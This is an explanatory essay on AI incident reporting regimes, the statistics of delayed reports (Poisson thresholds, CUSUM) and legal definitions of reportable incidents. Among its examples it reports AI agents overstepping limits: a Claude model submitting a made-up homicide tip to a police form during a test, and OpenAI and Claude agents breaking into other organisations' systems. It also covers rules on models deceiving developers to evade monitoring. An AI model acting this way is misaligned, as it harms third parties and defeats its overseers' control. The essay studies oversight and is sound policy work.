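# Incident reporting for deployed AI systems and the cost of late reports

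## What an incident report is and where time is lost

An AI incident report is a notice, usually from a company to a public authority, that an AI system has caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted outside the limits its operator set. The practice comes from industries such as aviation, drug making and nuclear power, where companies have reported accidents and close calls for decades and regulators use the reports to warn others. US road-safety officials extended it to driver-assistance software and robotaxis in 2021, and lawmakers in Europe, China and several American states have since begun to extend it to the companies that build large language models.

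On 24 April 2024, for example, a test car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was driving itself through Las Vegas with a safety driver aboard when its software braked too hard for a cyclist alongside. A motorcyclist speeding up, apparently to overtake, ran into the back of it. Four days later in San Francisco, a Zoox car braked hard because its software wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle coming up between lanes, and the motorcycle hit it from behind. Zoox reported each crash the next day to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, according to the chronology NHTSA published with the later recall. A rule called the Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance.

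NHTSA opened an investigation on 10 May and asked Zoox for records of hard braking that the software had commanded. NHTSA's closing notice, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), reports that the software contributed to four collisions, each with a vulnerable road user, and that three of them caused injuries. The order did not require Zoox to report one of the four, so NHTSA apparently learned of that crash only because it asked. Zoox sent new software to its test cars in July and to its driverless vehicles in November. It argued for months that the braking was not a safety defect, but filed a recall in March 2025.

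Two hard stops in four days, each with a motorcycle close behind, gave NHTSA grounds to demand data that only Zoox held, whereas one in a fleet of 258 could have looked like bad luck. Zoox put an interim containment measure in place the day after each crash, so the reports did not prompt the first precaution, but they let someone outside the company check that the later repair worked.

### Terms

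An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or acted outside what its operator allowed. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats near misses as one kind of incident, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two US security agencies keep the two apart in guidance they published in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance also counts an agent's breach of its operator's controls as an incident, even when nobody outside the company is affected. Statutes mostly use their own, narrower terms.

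The provider is the company that develops an AI system and puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses a provider's system in its own work, such as a hospital that buys software to read scans. Zoox is both, because it writes the driving software and runs the cars. With language models, the provider and deployer are often separate firms, so the firm that sees a failure may not be able to repair it.

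A reporting regime is the set of rules on who must report which events, to whom, by when, and what happens next.

### What reports are for

People who design incident report forms disagree about what the forms should collect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a disagreement about what the reports are for. A report can alert people to one grave event, add to a count that reveals a pattern, or help investigators learn a cause.

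One report is enough to raise an alarm. In April 2025 a Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas braked hard and still struck a passenger car. Zoox found that the problem occurred at speeds above 40 miles per hour when another vehicle edged out of a driveway at right angles, as Claims Journal (2025) reported that May. After this one crash, Zoox notified NHTSA on 13 April and had new software on every affected vehicle by 17 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025).

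Finding a pattern takes many reports, but each can be brief, giving only the system, the software version, the date, and what happened. The reports have to be comparable, and most incidents have to be reported. Hoefer gives the example of control failures in AI agents, where a collection of odd episodes that are easy to dismiss individually can reveal which safeguards keep failing.

Finding the cause of an incident requires detailed information about that case, including activity logs, the instructions the system had received, and a record of who changed what beforehand. Much of this is unknown on the day of the report, which is why CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends an independent investigative agency to find what reporters don't yet know.

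Late reports do the most harm to the search for patterns across incidents. A grave event usually has other witnesses, such as police, hospitals and journalists, so the authority may hear of it even if the company is slow. An inquiry into its cause that starts a month late loses that month and perhaps some logs. Small events often appear only in the company's own data, and when those reports arrive late, the recent count stays low. To an official reading the file, a dangerous system with late reports then looks the same as a safe one. If Zoox had sent its San Francisco report six months late, NHTSA would have had only one motorcycle crash on file through the summer of 2024.

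### From event to public knowledge

Incident reporting has six steps: the event, awareness, the report, recognition of a signal, action to remedy the failure, and public knowledge. Awareness is the moment when the party with the duty to report knows of the event. A signal is a count or pattern of reports unusual enough to justify an investigation. The five intervals between the steps are noticing, filing, recognition, response and publication.

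An incident takes a long time to notice when no monitor is checking for that kind of failure. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test that Anthropic was running on randomly selected web pages, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up recollection about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached any detective. According to the police account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the episode on 28 September and told the department on 7 October. Slow detection is not limited to Anthropic. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

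Companies are slow to file incident reports when they are unsure of the facts or afraid that what they write will be used against them. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that plaintiffs' lawyers hope to find candid written accounts of harm in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents. The cause of any particular delay is harder to establish. An OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, a government agency, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and notified the Australian government in mid-September, according to a Guardian story relayed in UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

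The reporting delay is the time from an event to the arrival of its report, and it includes both noticing the event and filing the report. An authority often sees only the total. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA complained of numerous reports about crashes that had happened "several months or more" earlier. Claims Journal (2025) reported that August that companies generally had one or five days after receiving notice of a crash to report it. Tesla blamed a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed. That explanation leaves open whether Tesla did not know about the crashes, in which case the deadline had not started, or knew and could not assemble the reports.

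Recognition is slow when reports go to different authorities. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the European Union, while Californian officials said the event fell below their state's mandatory threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. A regulator that must read each report by hand will also slow down as it receives more of them.

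Response is delayed when the company and the regulator disagree about whether a fault is a defect. NHTSA and Zoox met repeatedly over the winter of 2024–25 while Zoox maintained that the hard braking was too mild and too rare to be a defect. Publication then waits for the formal step to finish. Zoox released its last software update on 7 November 2024, four months before the recall notice that describes the fault.

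The Zoox crashes and the police tip lost their time in different places:

| Interval | Runs from | Zoox hard braking, 2024–25 | False police tip, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | event to awareness | one day at most | 72 days |
| Filing | awareness to report | one day at most | 9 days |
| Recognition | report to signal | 11 days after the San Francisco report | no pattern needed |
| Response | signal to action | 181 days to the last software update | Anthropic ended the test itself |
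| Publication | action to public knowledge | 126 days to the recall notice | 2 days after police heard |

Zoox reported within a day, and most of the time in its case went on the repair and the dispute. Anthropic took 81 days to tell the police, but it did not know about the incident for the first 72. A deadline of 72 hours from awareness would have saved six days at most. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, and nearly all of that delay was in detection. A provider that finds its own failure may also act before it reports, as both companies did.

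### Why testing before release is not enough

Incident reports matter largely because developers cannot catch every failure before release, partly because some failures are too rare to show up reliably in tests. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations. A developer that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it even once, since 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095. A service with a million conversations a day will produce it about ten times daily. The calculation also overstates the chance of catching the failure in testing, because it assumes that test conversations resemble real ones.

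Some conditions rarely come up in testing. On 20 June 2026 a driverless Zoox vehicle struggled in heavy smoke, then braked and stopped near a fire scene. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox recalled the software on 105 vehicles and added smoke detection (TTNews, *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*). By the definitions above, this was a near miss. The recalled software had been on the road since 23 April, 58 days before the incident (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026). Software updates add to the problem, because each one changes the system that earlier tests examined.

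People use general-purpose models in ways that nobody planned for. Wei and Heim point out that people apply these models in almost any field and that some of the models' abilities are discovered only after release. The Philadelphia test shows how hard it is to list the dangers in advance. According to the company's account in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had instructed Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. These instructions did not rule out submitting ordinary forms, such as the one on a police tip page.

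A company sees only part of what happens when its AI systems are used, which is a reason to share incident reports outside the company. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of an AI failure may be scattered among cloud providers, partner firms and the developers who build on a model. Companies also learn from each other where to look. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed its own models and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* reported. Knowledge of incidents is also spread out in aviation. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the US aviation regulator, mostly through one central system but also through at least ten others.

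A regulator sees more incidents but has less detail about each one. NHTSA could compare the two motorcycle crashes, but it needed Zoox's braking records to find the fourth collision.

### The main kinds of regime

The most established reporting rules are those for specific sectors. Carmakers report to NHTSA, and makers of medical devices report to the Food and Drug Administration. Laws written for AI are newer. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found reporting mandates for general-purpose systems only in China and the European Union. California's law has applied since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois start at the beginning of 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Voluntary schemes include the channels in the October 2026 US guidance and NASA's confidential system for pilots and other aviation staff. Where no reporting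 duty applies, companies still decide for themselves how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

Public databases collect incidents that would have become known without them. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that scans the news, and volunteers can submit cases to the AI Incident Database, which McGregor began in 2018. He had hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a shared collection of incident data. Eight years later, he writes that this has not happened as he had hoped.

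## How late reports weaken the detection of a failure pattern

A regulator that counts reports can't count an incident until its report arrives, so how soon a failure pattern shows up in the count depends on how many extra incidents the failure causes and how long their reports take. Statisticians describe these delays with the delay distribution, F(t), the share of reports that arrive within time t of the incident. If F(30 days) is 0.5, half the reports of today's incidents will arrive within 30 days.

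Most reports often arrive soon after the event, while a few arrive much later. *Factors influencing the timeliness of reporting highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreaks* found that half of European countries' reports of bird-flu outbreaks arrived within 10 days of the suspected start and 90% within 45 days, but 1% took more than 163 days and one took 604. Delays also vary with the kind of event. *Timeliness of recording in the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD)* (Leite, Andrews and Thomas, 2017) compared hospital diagnoses with the records of British family doctors. Within a month of the hospital's entry, family doctors had recorded 84% of cases of Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, but only 50% of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can be severe.

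Comparable figures for AI are scarce. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found a mean delay of 170 days for 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database. The curve they fitted has a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports raises the mean. These delays run from the incident to a media report, and a company's notice to a regulator may be faster or slower.

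### A worked example

In an invented example, a regulator receives an average of four crash reports a month about a fleet of cars with driver-assistance software. The reports arrive independently, so the monthly number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly n reports is e^(−λ) λ^n / n! when the average is λ. The regulator gets between two and six reports in four months out of five. It opens an investigation whenever a month brings nine or more, which happens by chance in 2.1% of months, or about once in four years.

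Then a faulty update doubles the crash rate to eight a month. If every report arrives in the month of its crash, each month has a 41% chance of nine or more reports, so the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.41, or about 2.5 months.

Now suppose only 30% of reports arrive in the month of the crash, 20% in the following month, and the remaining 50% six months after the crash. Reports of ordinary crashes still come in at four a month, because late reports of old crashes make up for the missing reports of new ones. Reports of the four extra crashes a month increase gradually, so the expected number of reports in month t after the update is 4 + 4·F(t), where F(t) is 0.3 in the first month, 0.5 from the second to the sixth, and 1 from the seventh.

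| Month after the update | Expected reports if prompt | Expected reports if delayed | Chance of an alarm by then, prompt | Chance of an alarm by then, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.2 | 41% | 8% |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 65% | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 79% | 34% |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 96% | 60% |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 97% | 76% |

The average wait for detection with delayed reports is 5.4 months, 2.9 months longer than with prompt ones. The update causes four extra crashes a month, so the longer wait leads to about 12 more crashes. In general, the number of incidents added by a delay in detection is the number of extra incidents per month multiplied by the delay in months.

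If only half of the extra reports arrive on time, the regulator gets much less than half of the extra chance of an alarm. When the average rises from four reports to eight, the monthly chance of an alarm goes from 2% to 41%, but when it rises only to six, the chance is 15%. A threshold high enough to prevent alarms in ordinary bad months will also prevent them in most months when only part of the increase is visible.

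In *Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks From Laboratory Data With Reporting Delays*, Noufaily, Farrington and colleagues apply a more general version of the arrivals formula to laboratory reports of infections. They write the rate of reports at time t as ρ(t) = ∫ μ(s) f(s, t−s) ds, where μ(s) is the rate of events at an earlier time s and f(s, t−s) is the probability density of a delay of t−s. The integral adds up the reports arriving today from events on all earlier days.

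The example assumes that the whole fleet installs the update on the same day, the amount of driving stays constant, and every crash is eventually reported. It also assumes that the regulator counts reports by arrival date and checks once a month. Finally, it assumes that the delay distribution stays the same after the update, which is doubtful when a fault produces a surge of cases. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) points out that delays can lengthen in a busy season because the health system is overloaded, or shorten because doctors and patients are more alert.

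Real counts also vary more than Poisson counts. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, but Abraham and colleagues found a variance 12 to 14 times the mean in their data on autonomous vehicles and deepfakes, which come largely from news coverage. With that much variation, a threshold of nine would produce false alarms far more often than once in four years. The regulator would have to raise the threshold and would then take longer to detect a real fault.

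### Four forms of delay

Two regimes with the same average delay can differ a good deal in what they let a regulator find.

The simplest case is a fixed lag, in which every report is late by the same amount. If all reports in the example come three months late, arrivals stay the same for three months and then jump to eight. The average wait for an alarm grows by slightly less than three months, because a chance alarm sometimes comes first. *Delay Optimal Event Detection on Ad Hoc Wireless Sensor Networks* (2011) reports a similar result for one setting, where the best achievable detection delay is the network's delay plus the delay that would exist without a network. A fixed lag delays detection but doesn't change the size of the jump, and the regulator knows exactly which months are complete.

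A spread lag, as in the worked example, delays some reports more than others and so flattens the rise. Its average delay of 3.2 months is close to the fixed lag's, and for a permanent fault the average wait is also about the same. The difference appears when the fault is temporary, which is common with software. Suppose the next update repairs the fault after three months. With prompt reports, or with the fixed three-month lag, the chance of an alarm within nine months of the faulty update is 82%. With the spread lag it is 64%, because the 12 extra reports are scattered over most of a year. (With no fault at all, the regulator would have an 18% chance of a false alarm over the same period.)

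When late reports flatten a rise in incidents, the rise can also go undetected because many monitoring systems keep recalculating what is normal from recent data. Struchen, Vial and Andersson (2017) warn in *Value of evidence from syndromic surveillance* that a slowly growing outbreak can then become part of the normal level. A regulator may also attribute a gradual increase over six months to more driving.

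Batch filing produces false spikes separated by periods with no reports. If the fleet in the example is healthy but the company files once a quarter, the regulator receives nothing for two months and then an average of 12 reports. Such a batch has an 85% chance of containing nine or more. Noufaily and colleagues describe the same distortion in Britain's laboratory surveillance, where batches of reports cause spikes in counts by report date even though infections do not spike. A company can also create a spike by clearing a backlog all at once, for instance after fixing a data-collection problem like the one Tesla blamed for its late reports.

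Batched reports weaken detection less when the regulator knows the filing schedule. It could then count reports by quarter and investigate at 18 or more, which would happen by chance in about 6% of quarters, equivalent to the original rule's 2% a month. If the rate doubled for the whole quarter, the next filing would trigger an alarm with 91% probability, but the regulator would have to wait for that filing. A regulator that doesn't know the schedule gets false alarms until it stops taking them seriously.

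Delay can also grow with severity, because companies that fear lawsuits may take longest to report injuries. Suppose one crash in eight injures someone, injury reports take six months, and all other reports are prompt. The delay reduces the total count only slightly, to an expected 7.5 reports after the update, and the monthly chance of an alarm is 34% instead of 41%. But for six months the regulator's file on the new version contains only minor crashes, so an official choosing among several alarms would probably leave this one until later.

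The British medical records show a similar pattern, though severity probably doesn't fully explain it. Guillain-Barré syndrome was the slowest of the four conditions to appear in family doctors' records, and a specialist's diagnosis has to be passed back to the family doctor. Abraham and colleagues propose deadlines in the opposite order, from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest.

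### Blaming the wrong software version

A regulator can sort reports by the date of the event or by the date of the report. Sorting by report date is easier, and Struchen and colleagues note that most disease-surveillance systems do it, partly because the date of the event is often unknown. If software changes every few months, a regulator who sorts by report date can attribute a failure to the wrong version.

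In the earlier example of a temporary fault, a faulty version is in use for months one to three and a repaired version from month four. The delays are the same as in the worked example.

| Months | Version in use | Crashes that happened | Reports that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Faulty | 24 | 17.2 |
| 4–6 | Repaired | 12 | 12.8 |
| 7–9 | Repaired | 12 | 18 |

When crashes are sorted by event date, they clearly double under the faulty version and return to normal with the repair. When they are sorted by report date, the worst quarter is the last one, when the repaired version had been running for three months, and more than half of the 12 extra crashes appear under that version. The regulator's first alarm also has a 23% chance of coming in months seven to nine. An investigator who started from that alarm would look for the fault in the wrong code and might conclude that the repair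 had stopped working.

Counting crashes by event date also has a weakness, because the counts for the latest months are always incomplete. At the end of the faulty version's first month, the regulator has on average 2.4 reports of that month's crashes, or 30% of the eight it will eventually receive. A normal month eventually brings four, so the faulty update looks at first like an improvement. The regulator can safely use event dates only if it corrects recent counts for reports still to come. These analyses are possible only if each report includes both dates and the software version at the time of the event.

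### Running totals

The rule in the worked example looks at one month at a time. Four consecutive months with 8, 7, 8 and 7 reports would be very unusual for a fleet that averages four a month, yet none reaches the threshold of nine. Tests that ignore past observations in this way can be slow to detect small changes (*Quickest Change Detection*, 2012).

 The statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, instead.

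In a simple CUSUM for the worked example, the regulator adds each month's number of reports to a running total and subtracts five, an allowance a little above the normal four. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero. When the total reaches five, the regulator investigates. A month with seven reports takes the total from zero to two, and a following month with eight takes it to five and triggers the alarm. In quiet times the total stays near zero because the allowance exceeds the average count. A false alarm occurs about once every 41 months, compared with once every 47 months under the original rule.

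When reports are prompt and the crash rate doubles, the running total shortens the average wait for detection only slightly, from 2.5 months to 2.3. For a smaller fault that raises the rate from four to six, it shortens the wait from 6.5 months to 4.9. Running totals also help when reports are late, because varying delays make a large jump look like a small one. With the delays in the worked example, the running total shortens the wait from 5.4 months to 4.7, and late reporting leads to about 10 extra crashes instead of 12.

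The theory explains why partial data delay detection so much. In the general form of the test, each new observation adds its log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a fault explains the observation than normal operation does. *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (KV, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) shows that when false alarms must be rare, the detection time is roughly h/I, where h is the alarm threshold and I is the average information per time step. For a Poisson count that rises from a to b, the information per month is b·ln(b/a) − (b − a). This is 1.55 for a rise from four to eight, but only 0.43 for a rise from four to six. Hiding half of the extra reports therefore removes nearly three quarters of the information.

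KV and colleagues studied sensors that send readings from factory machines over an unreliable wireless link, which resends each lost reading until it gets through. Unsent readings wait in a queue, which delays detection, and sampling too often lengthens the queue. Their test also uses failed transmissions as evidence, since a machine that starts to vibrate can disturb its own wireless link. By analogy, a regulator may have reason to look more closely at a company whose reports slow down just after an update.

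### Evidence from disease and vaccine monitoring

Regulators of AI systems have little experience with these tests, but public-health agencies have used them on delayed data for years.

Struchen and colleagues added simulated disease outbreaks to simulated records of cattle deaths, based on Swiss data in which farmers reported over 80% of on-farm deaths within a week. They set each alarm threshold so that a typical year would have no false alarms. A method that looked for unusually high daily counts took a median of 11 days to find small outbreaks when reports were immediate. With delayed reports, it took 23.5 days, even though the method allowed for the delay, and it missed almost half of the outbreaks. For large outbreaks, the median rose from 5 days to 7.

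A second method accumulated evidence over 30 days and was much less sensitive to delay. Its median detection time for small outbreaks rose from 7 days to 7.5, and it found 92% of them with or without the delay. But the method needs an advance estimate of what an outbreak looks like, and it missed more small outbreaks when the researchers gave it an estimate based on large, steep ones. Methods that accumulate evidence also did better in other comparisons, though by a smaller margin. In *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance*, CUSUM, which also accumulates evidence, was the fastest of six algorithms on average, about a fifth faster than the slowest but only slightly ahead of the next two.

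Noufaily and colleagues calculated how much recent data a test should include. In their example, infections double from 10 to 20 a week in an outbreak, and 15% of results arrive in the same week and half in the next. A test that uses only the current week has a 22% chance of detecting the outbreak in its first week. A test that also includes the two previous weeks has a 96% chance of detecting it by the third week, on average 1.4 weeks after the first. The test compares the number of results that have arrived with the number that would normally have arrived by then, so late results alone do not make a week look quiet.

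Vaccine monitors in the United States and elsewhere repeat their tests as new health records come in. They often use the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which compares the number of adverse events so far with the number expected and accounts for the repeated testing. Samiullah, Buttery and colleagues explain in *Framework for Implementation of Poisson MaxSPRT Technique with Variations for Vaccine Safety* that an older version of the test was hard to use routinely because its results depended heavily on the size of risk chosen in advance. They add that a new vaccine or a new kind of adverse event has no data on past reporting delays, so monitors must estimate the delay from the data as they arrive. A regulator monitoring a new kind of AI agent would have the same difficulty.

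If monitors ignore reporting delays, they compare the events reported so far with an expected number that is too high, so a real problem looks smaller than it is. In *Near real‐time vaccine safety surveillance with partially accrued data*, Greene, Kulldorff and colleagues (2011) scaled the expected number to the share of hospital data that had probably arrived, which avoided a bias against finding problems early in the season. In an example from Yih (2013), accounting for missing records reduces the expected number of events from 3.3 to 1.5.

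*Near real-time vaccine safety surveillance using United Kingdom electronic health records* (Leite, 2018) describes a case in which faster data would have made hardly any difference. Leite examined whether British family doctors' records could reveal an increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome after flu vaccination in people aged 65 and over. In the 2013–14 season, the chance of detecting a fourfold increase was 78%. Removing every delay would have raised it to 81%, but the alarm would have come no earlier. The condition is so rare that the records would normally contain only about two cases per season. More patients would have helped, and *Do delays in data availability limit the implementation* (Leite, Thomas and Andrews, 2018) therefore recommends expanding the database.

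That result is for the end of the season, when most of the late records had arrived. By December the chance of detecting a fourfold increase was only 44%, partly because less of the season had passed. Most people who wanted the vaccine had already had it by then, so an alarm would have protected few of them.

### When delay matters little

The table below repeats this calculation for fleets of different sizes. In each row, a fault doubles the number of crashes, reports arrive with the same delays as in the worked example, and the regulator sets the alarm so that false alarms occur in about 2% of months (under 1% in the first row, because counts are whole numbers).

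| Reports a month, before and after the fault | Alarm at | Average wait, prompt | Average wait, delayed | Extra crashes due to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 → 0.8 | 3 | 21.1 months | 24.2 months | 1 |
| 4 → 8 | 9 | 2.5 months | 5.4 months | 12 |
| 40 → 80 | 54 | 1.0 month | 1.7 months | 30 |
| 400 → 800 | 442 | 1.0 month | 1.0 month | 0 |

With very few reports, the regulator waits almost two years even if all of them are prompt, and late reporting adds about 15% to the wait. This is close to Leite's situation. With hundreds of reports a month, the 30% that arrive promptly are enough to trigger the alarm at the first check. Delay does more harm at rates in between. At 40 reports a month it adds only three weeks, but more crashes happen in those three weeks than in the 2.9 months it adds in the smaller fleet. A very high rate protects against delay only when the prompt reports alone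 are enough to reveal the fault.

Delay also does little harm to detection when a single grave event justifies an investigation, because the regulator does not need to accumulate reports and often learns of the event elsewhere first. But when a grave event has no outside witnesses, such as an AI agent's unnoticed intrusion into a computer system, the regulator depends on the company's report, and a late report delays detection by the same amount of time.

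Missing reports can be a bigger problem than late ones. Abraham and colleagues compared autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collisions that companies must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months never produced a statistically significant match, so they ruled out delay as the main reason for the difference. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state registered up to 22 collisions, and correcting for lateness cannot recover events that nobody reported.

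The tolerable delay also depends on how fast the harm grows. Bonačić Marinović, Swaan and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Reporting Timeliness to Improve Outbreak Control*, judged Dutch reporting fast enough to prevent the spread of hepatitis A and B but too slow for measles, mumps, whooping cough and shigellosis. The fleet in the worked example causes four extra crashes a month for as long as the fault remains. If the company were adding cars, or installing the faulty update on more of them each week, each month of delay would add more crashes than the one before.

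## Deciding which events must be reported

The worked example in the last section assumed that every crash is eventually reported. Many AI failures never are, because no rule requires companies to report that kind of event. Lawmakers can base the duty to report on harm, behaviour or near misses. Under a harm trigger, a company must report when its system has hurt someone or damaged something. Under a behaviour trigger, it must report when the system does something the rule names, such as evading its developer's monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. Under a near-miss trigger, it must report close calls as well.

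The choice of which events must be reported can affect how soon a report arrives more than the filing deadline does. Suppose a faulty update makes a company's AI agents overstep their limits four times a month on average, and one breach in 20 harms somebody. Under a behaviour trigger, which covers every breach, the first reportable event comes about a week after the update, on average. Under a harm trigger, which covers only breaches that harm somebody, it comes after five months on average, when the agents will have overstepped about 20 times. Cutting the filing deadline from California's 15 days to the 72 hours in New York's new law would save 12 days. The comparison assumes that the company notices harmless breaches, which is often doubtful.

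Requiring a report only after harm occurs works tolerably well for failures that often do a little damage, because early cases warn of later ones, but it works badly when the first harm may be a disaster. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) would require action before harm when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the risky event and its result. For example, a developer might find that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon and never learn what that person did next. Health officials have long required early reports of a few diseases. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox.

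### Narrow and wide definitions

A long list of reportable events can take time away from containing incidents, because the people who could write the reports are often the ones doing the containment. It also brings in trivial reports and creates documents that plaintiffs' lawyers can use to question a company, even about minor lapses. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that the definitions US agencies published in October 2026 will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, even though they are voluntary.

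Trivial reports make serious faults harder to detect if the regulator counts only the total number of reports. Take the fleet from the last section, which produces four crash reports a month, and suppose that a wider rule adds 36 reports a month about trivial faults. To keep false alarms as rare as before, the regulator must raise its alarm threshold from nine reports a month to 54. When a faulty update then adds four crashes a month, the monthly chance of an alarm is about 8% instead of 41%, and the average wait grows from 2.5 months to about a year. But if each report gives the type of event, the regulator can count crashes separately and the wait returns to 2.5 months. The risk of too many reports is therefore a better reason to record the event type on the form than to exclude trivial events.

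Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue for a broad definition of a reportable event. If companies report only mass casualties and enormous damage, they argue, officials learn little that they would not have learned anyway. Arnold and Llerena would choose events by how much a report would change what the government or the public understands about the risks. These would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would require reports on more kinds of events when a report takes a few lines than when the company must give a full account. State laws currently require little more than a date and a brief summary, so on this view they could cover far more events.

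Gomez and colleagues add that developers hold nearly all the early evidence of most kinds of AI incident and have the least incentive to share it. A short notice takes little time to write, which addresses most of the complaint about burden. It does less to address concerns about lawsuits, because a lawyer can learn from even two lines which records to demand.

### The definitions now in use

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses the term "serious incident". It means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

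- a person's death or serious harm to health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU AI Act requires two groups to report serious incidents. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Article 55 applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

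The Commission explained Article 73 in draft guidance that it opened for comment in September 2025. *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, summarises the thresholds. A stay in hospital counts as serious harm to health. Damage to property must exceed 5% of the purchase price. A disruption is irreversible if, for instance, someone must rebuild specialised equipment or an authority loses its patient records. Discrimination is reportable only if it is serious and affects many people. A provider must also report incidents that its system causes through a human decision, for example if its software misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment.

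The draft also limits what a regulator could learn from counting Article 73 reports. Where another EU law already requires equivalent reports, as it does for banks and energy networks, the provider files under that law and reports only the fundamental-rights part of the event under the AI Act. An AI regulator looking for failure patterns in those sectors would also need the reports sent to the other authority.

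The EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, and the Article 73 reporting duty will probably be delayed with them. The draft guidance expressly excludes Article 55, the duty on general-purpose models. For those models, Fischer and Presta point to separate, non-binding Commission guidelines that count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

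American state laws use a different term. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to report a "critical safety incident". The three laws define it identically, with four categories:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or property damage;
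- a catastrophic risk becomes real, which means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

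Gomez and colleagues found that the deception clause is the only trigger in SB 53 or the EU Act that applies without confirmed harm, apart from a partial exception for fundamental rights.

The US agencies chose a trigger based on how the AI behaves. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, introduces the term "SI control incident". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. The term covers cases in development, testing or use where AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. The agencies' examples include making payments, messaging outsiders and controlling physical machinery without authorisation. Companies that have met their legal duties can share such incidents voluntarily with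 NIST and the NSA.

The word "significant" has no fixed meaning here. The agencies leave a common severity score to future work and ask each company to set its own criteria, so two companies could treat the same event differently, which would make their counts hard to compare.

The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot. His firm sells security services, but his objection is reasonable, because a company may not know on the first day whether its agent went wrong by itself or obeyed a planted command. NIST may deal with such cases elsewhere. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it plans to revise its main guide to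 incident response and is considering a separate part on misuse and malfunction.

### The Hugging Face breach

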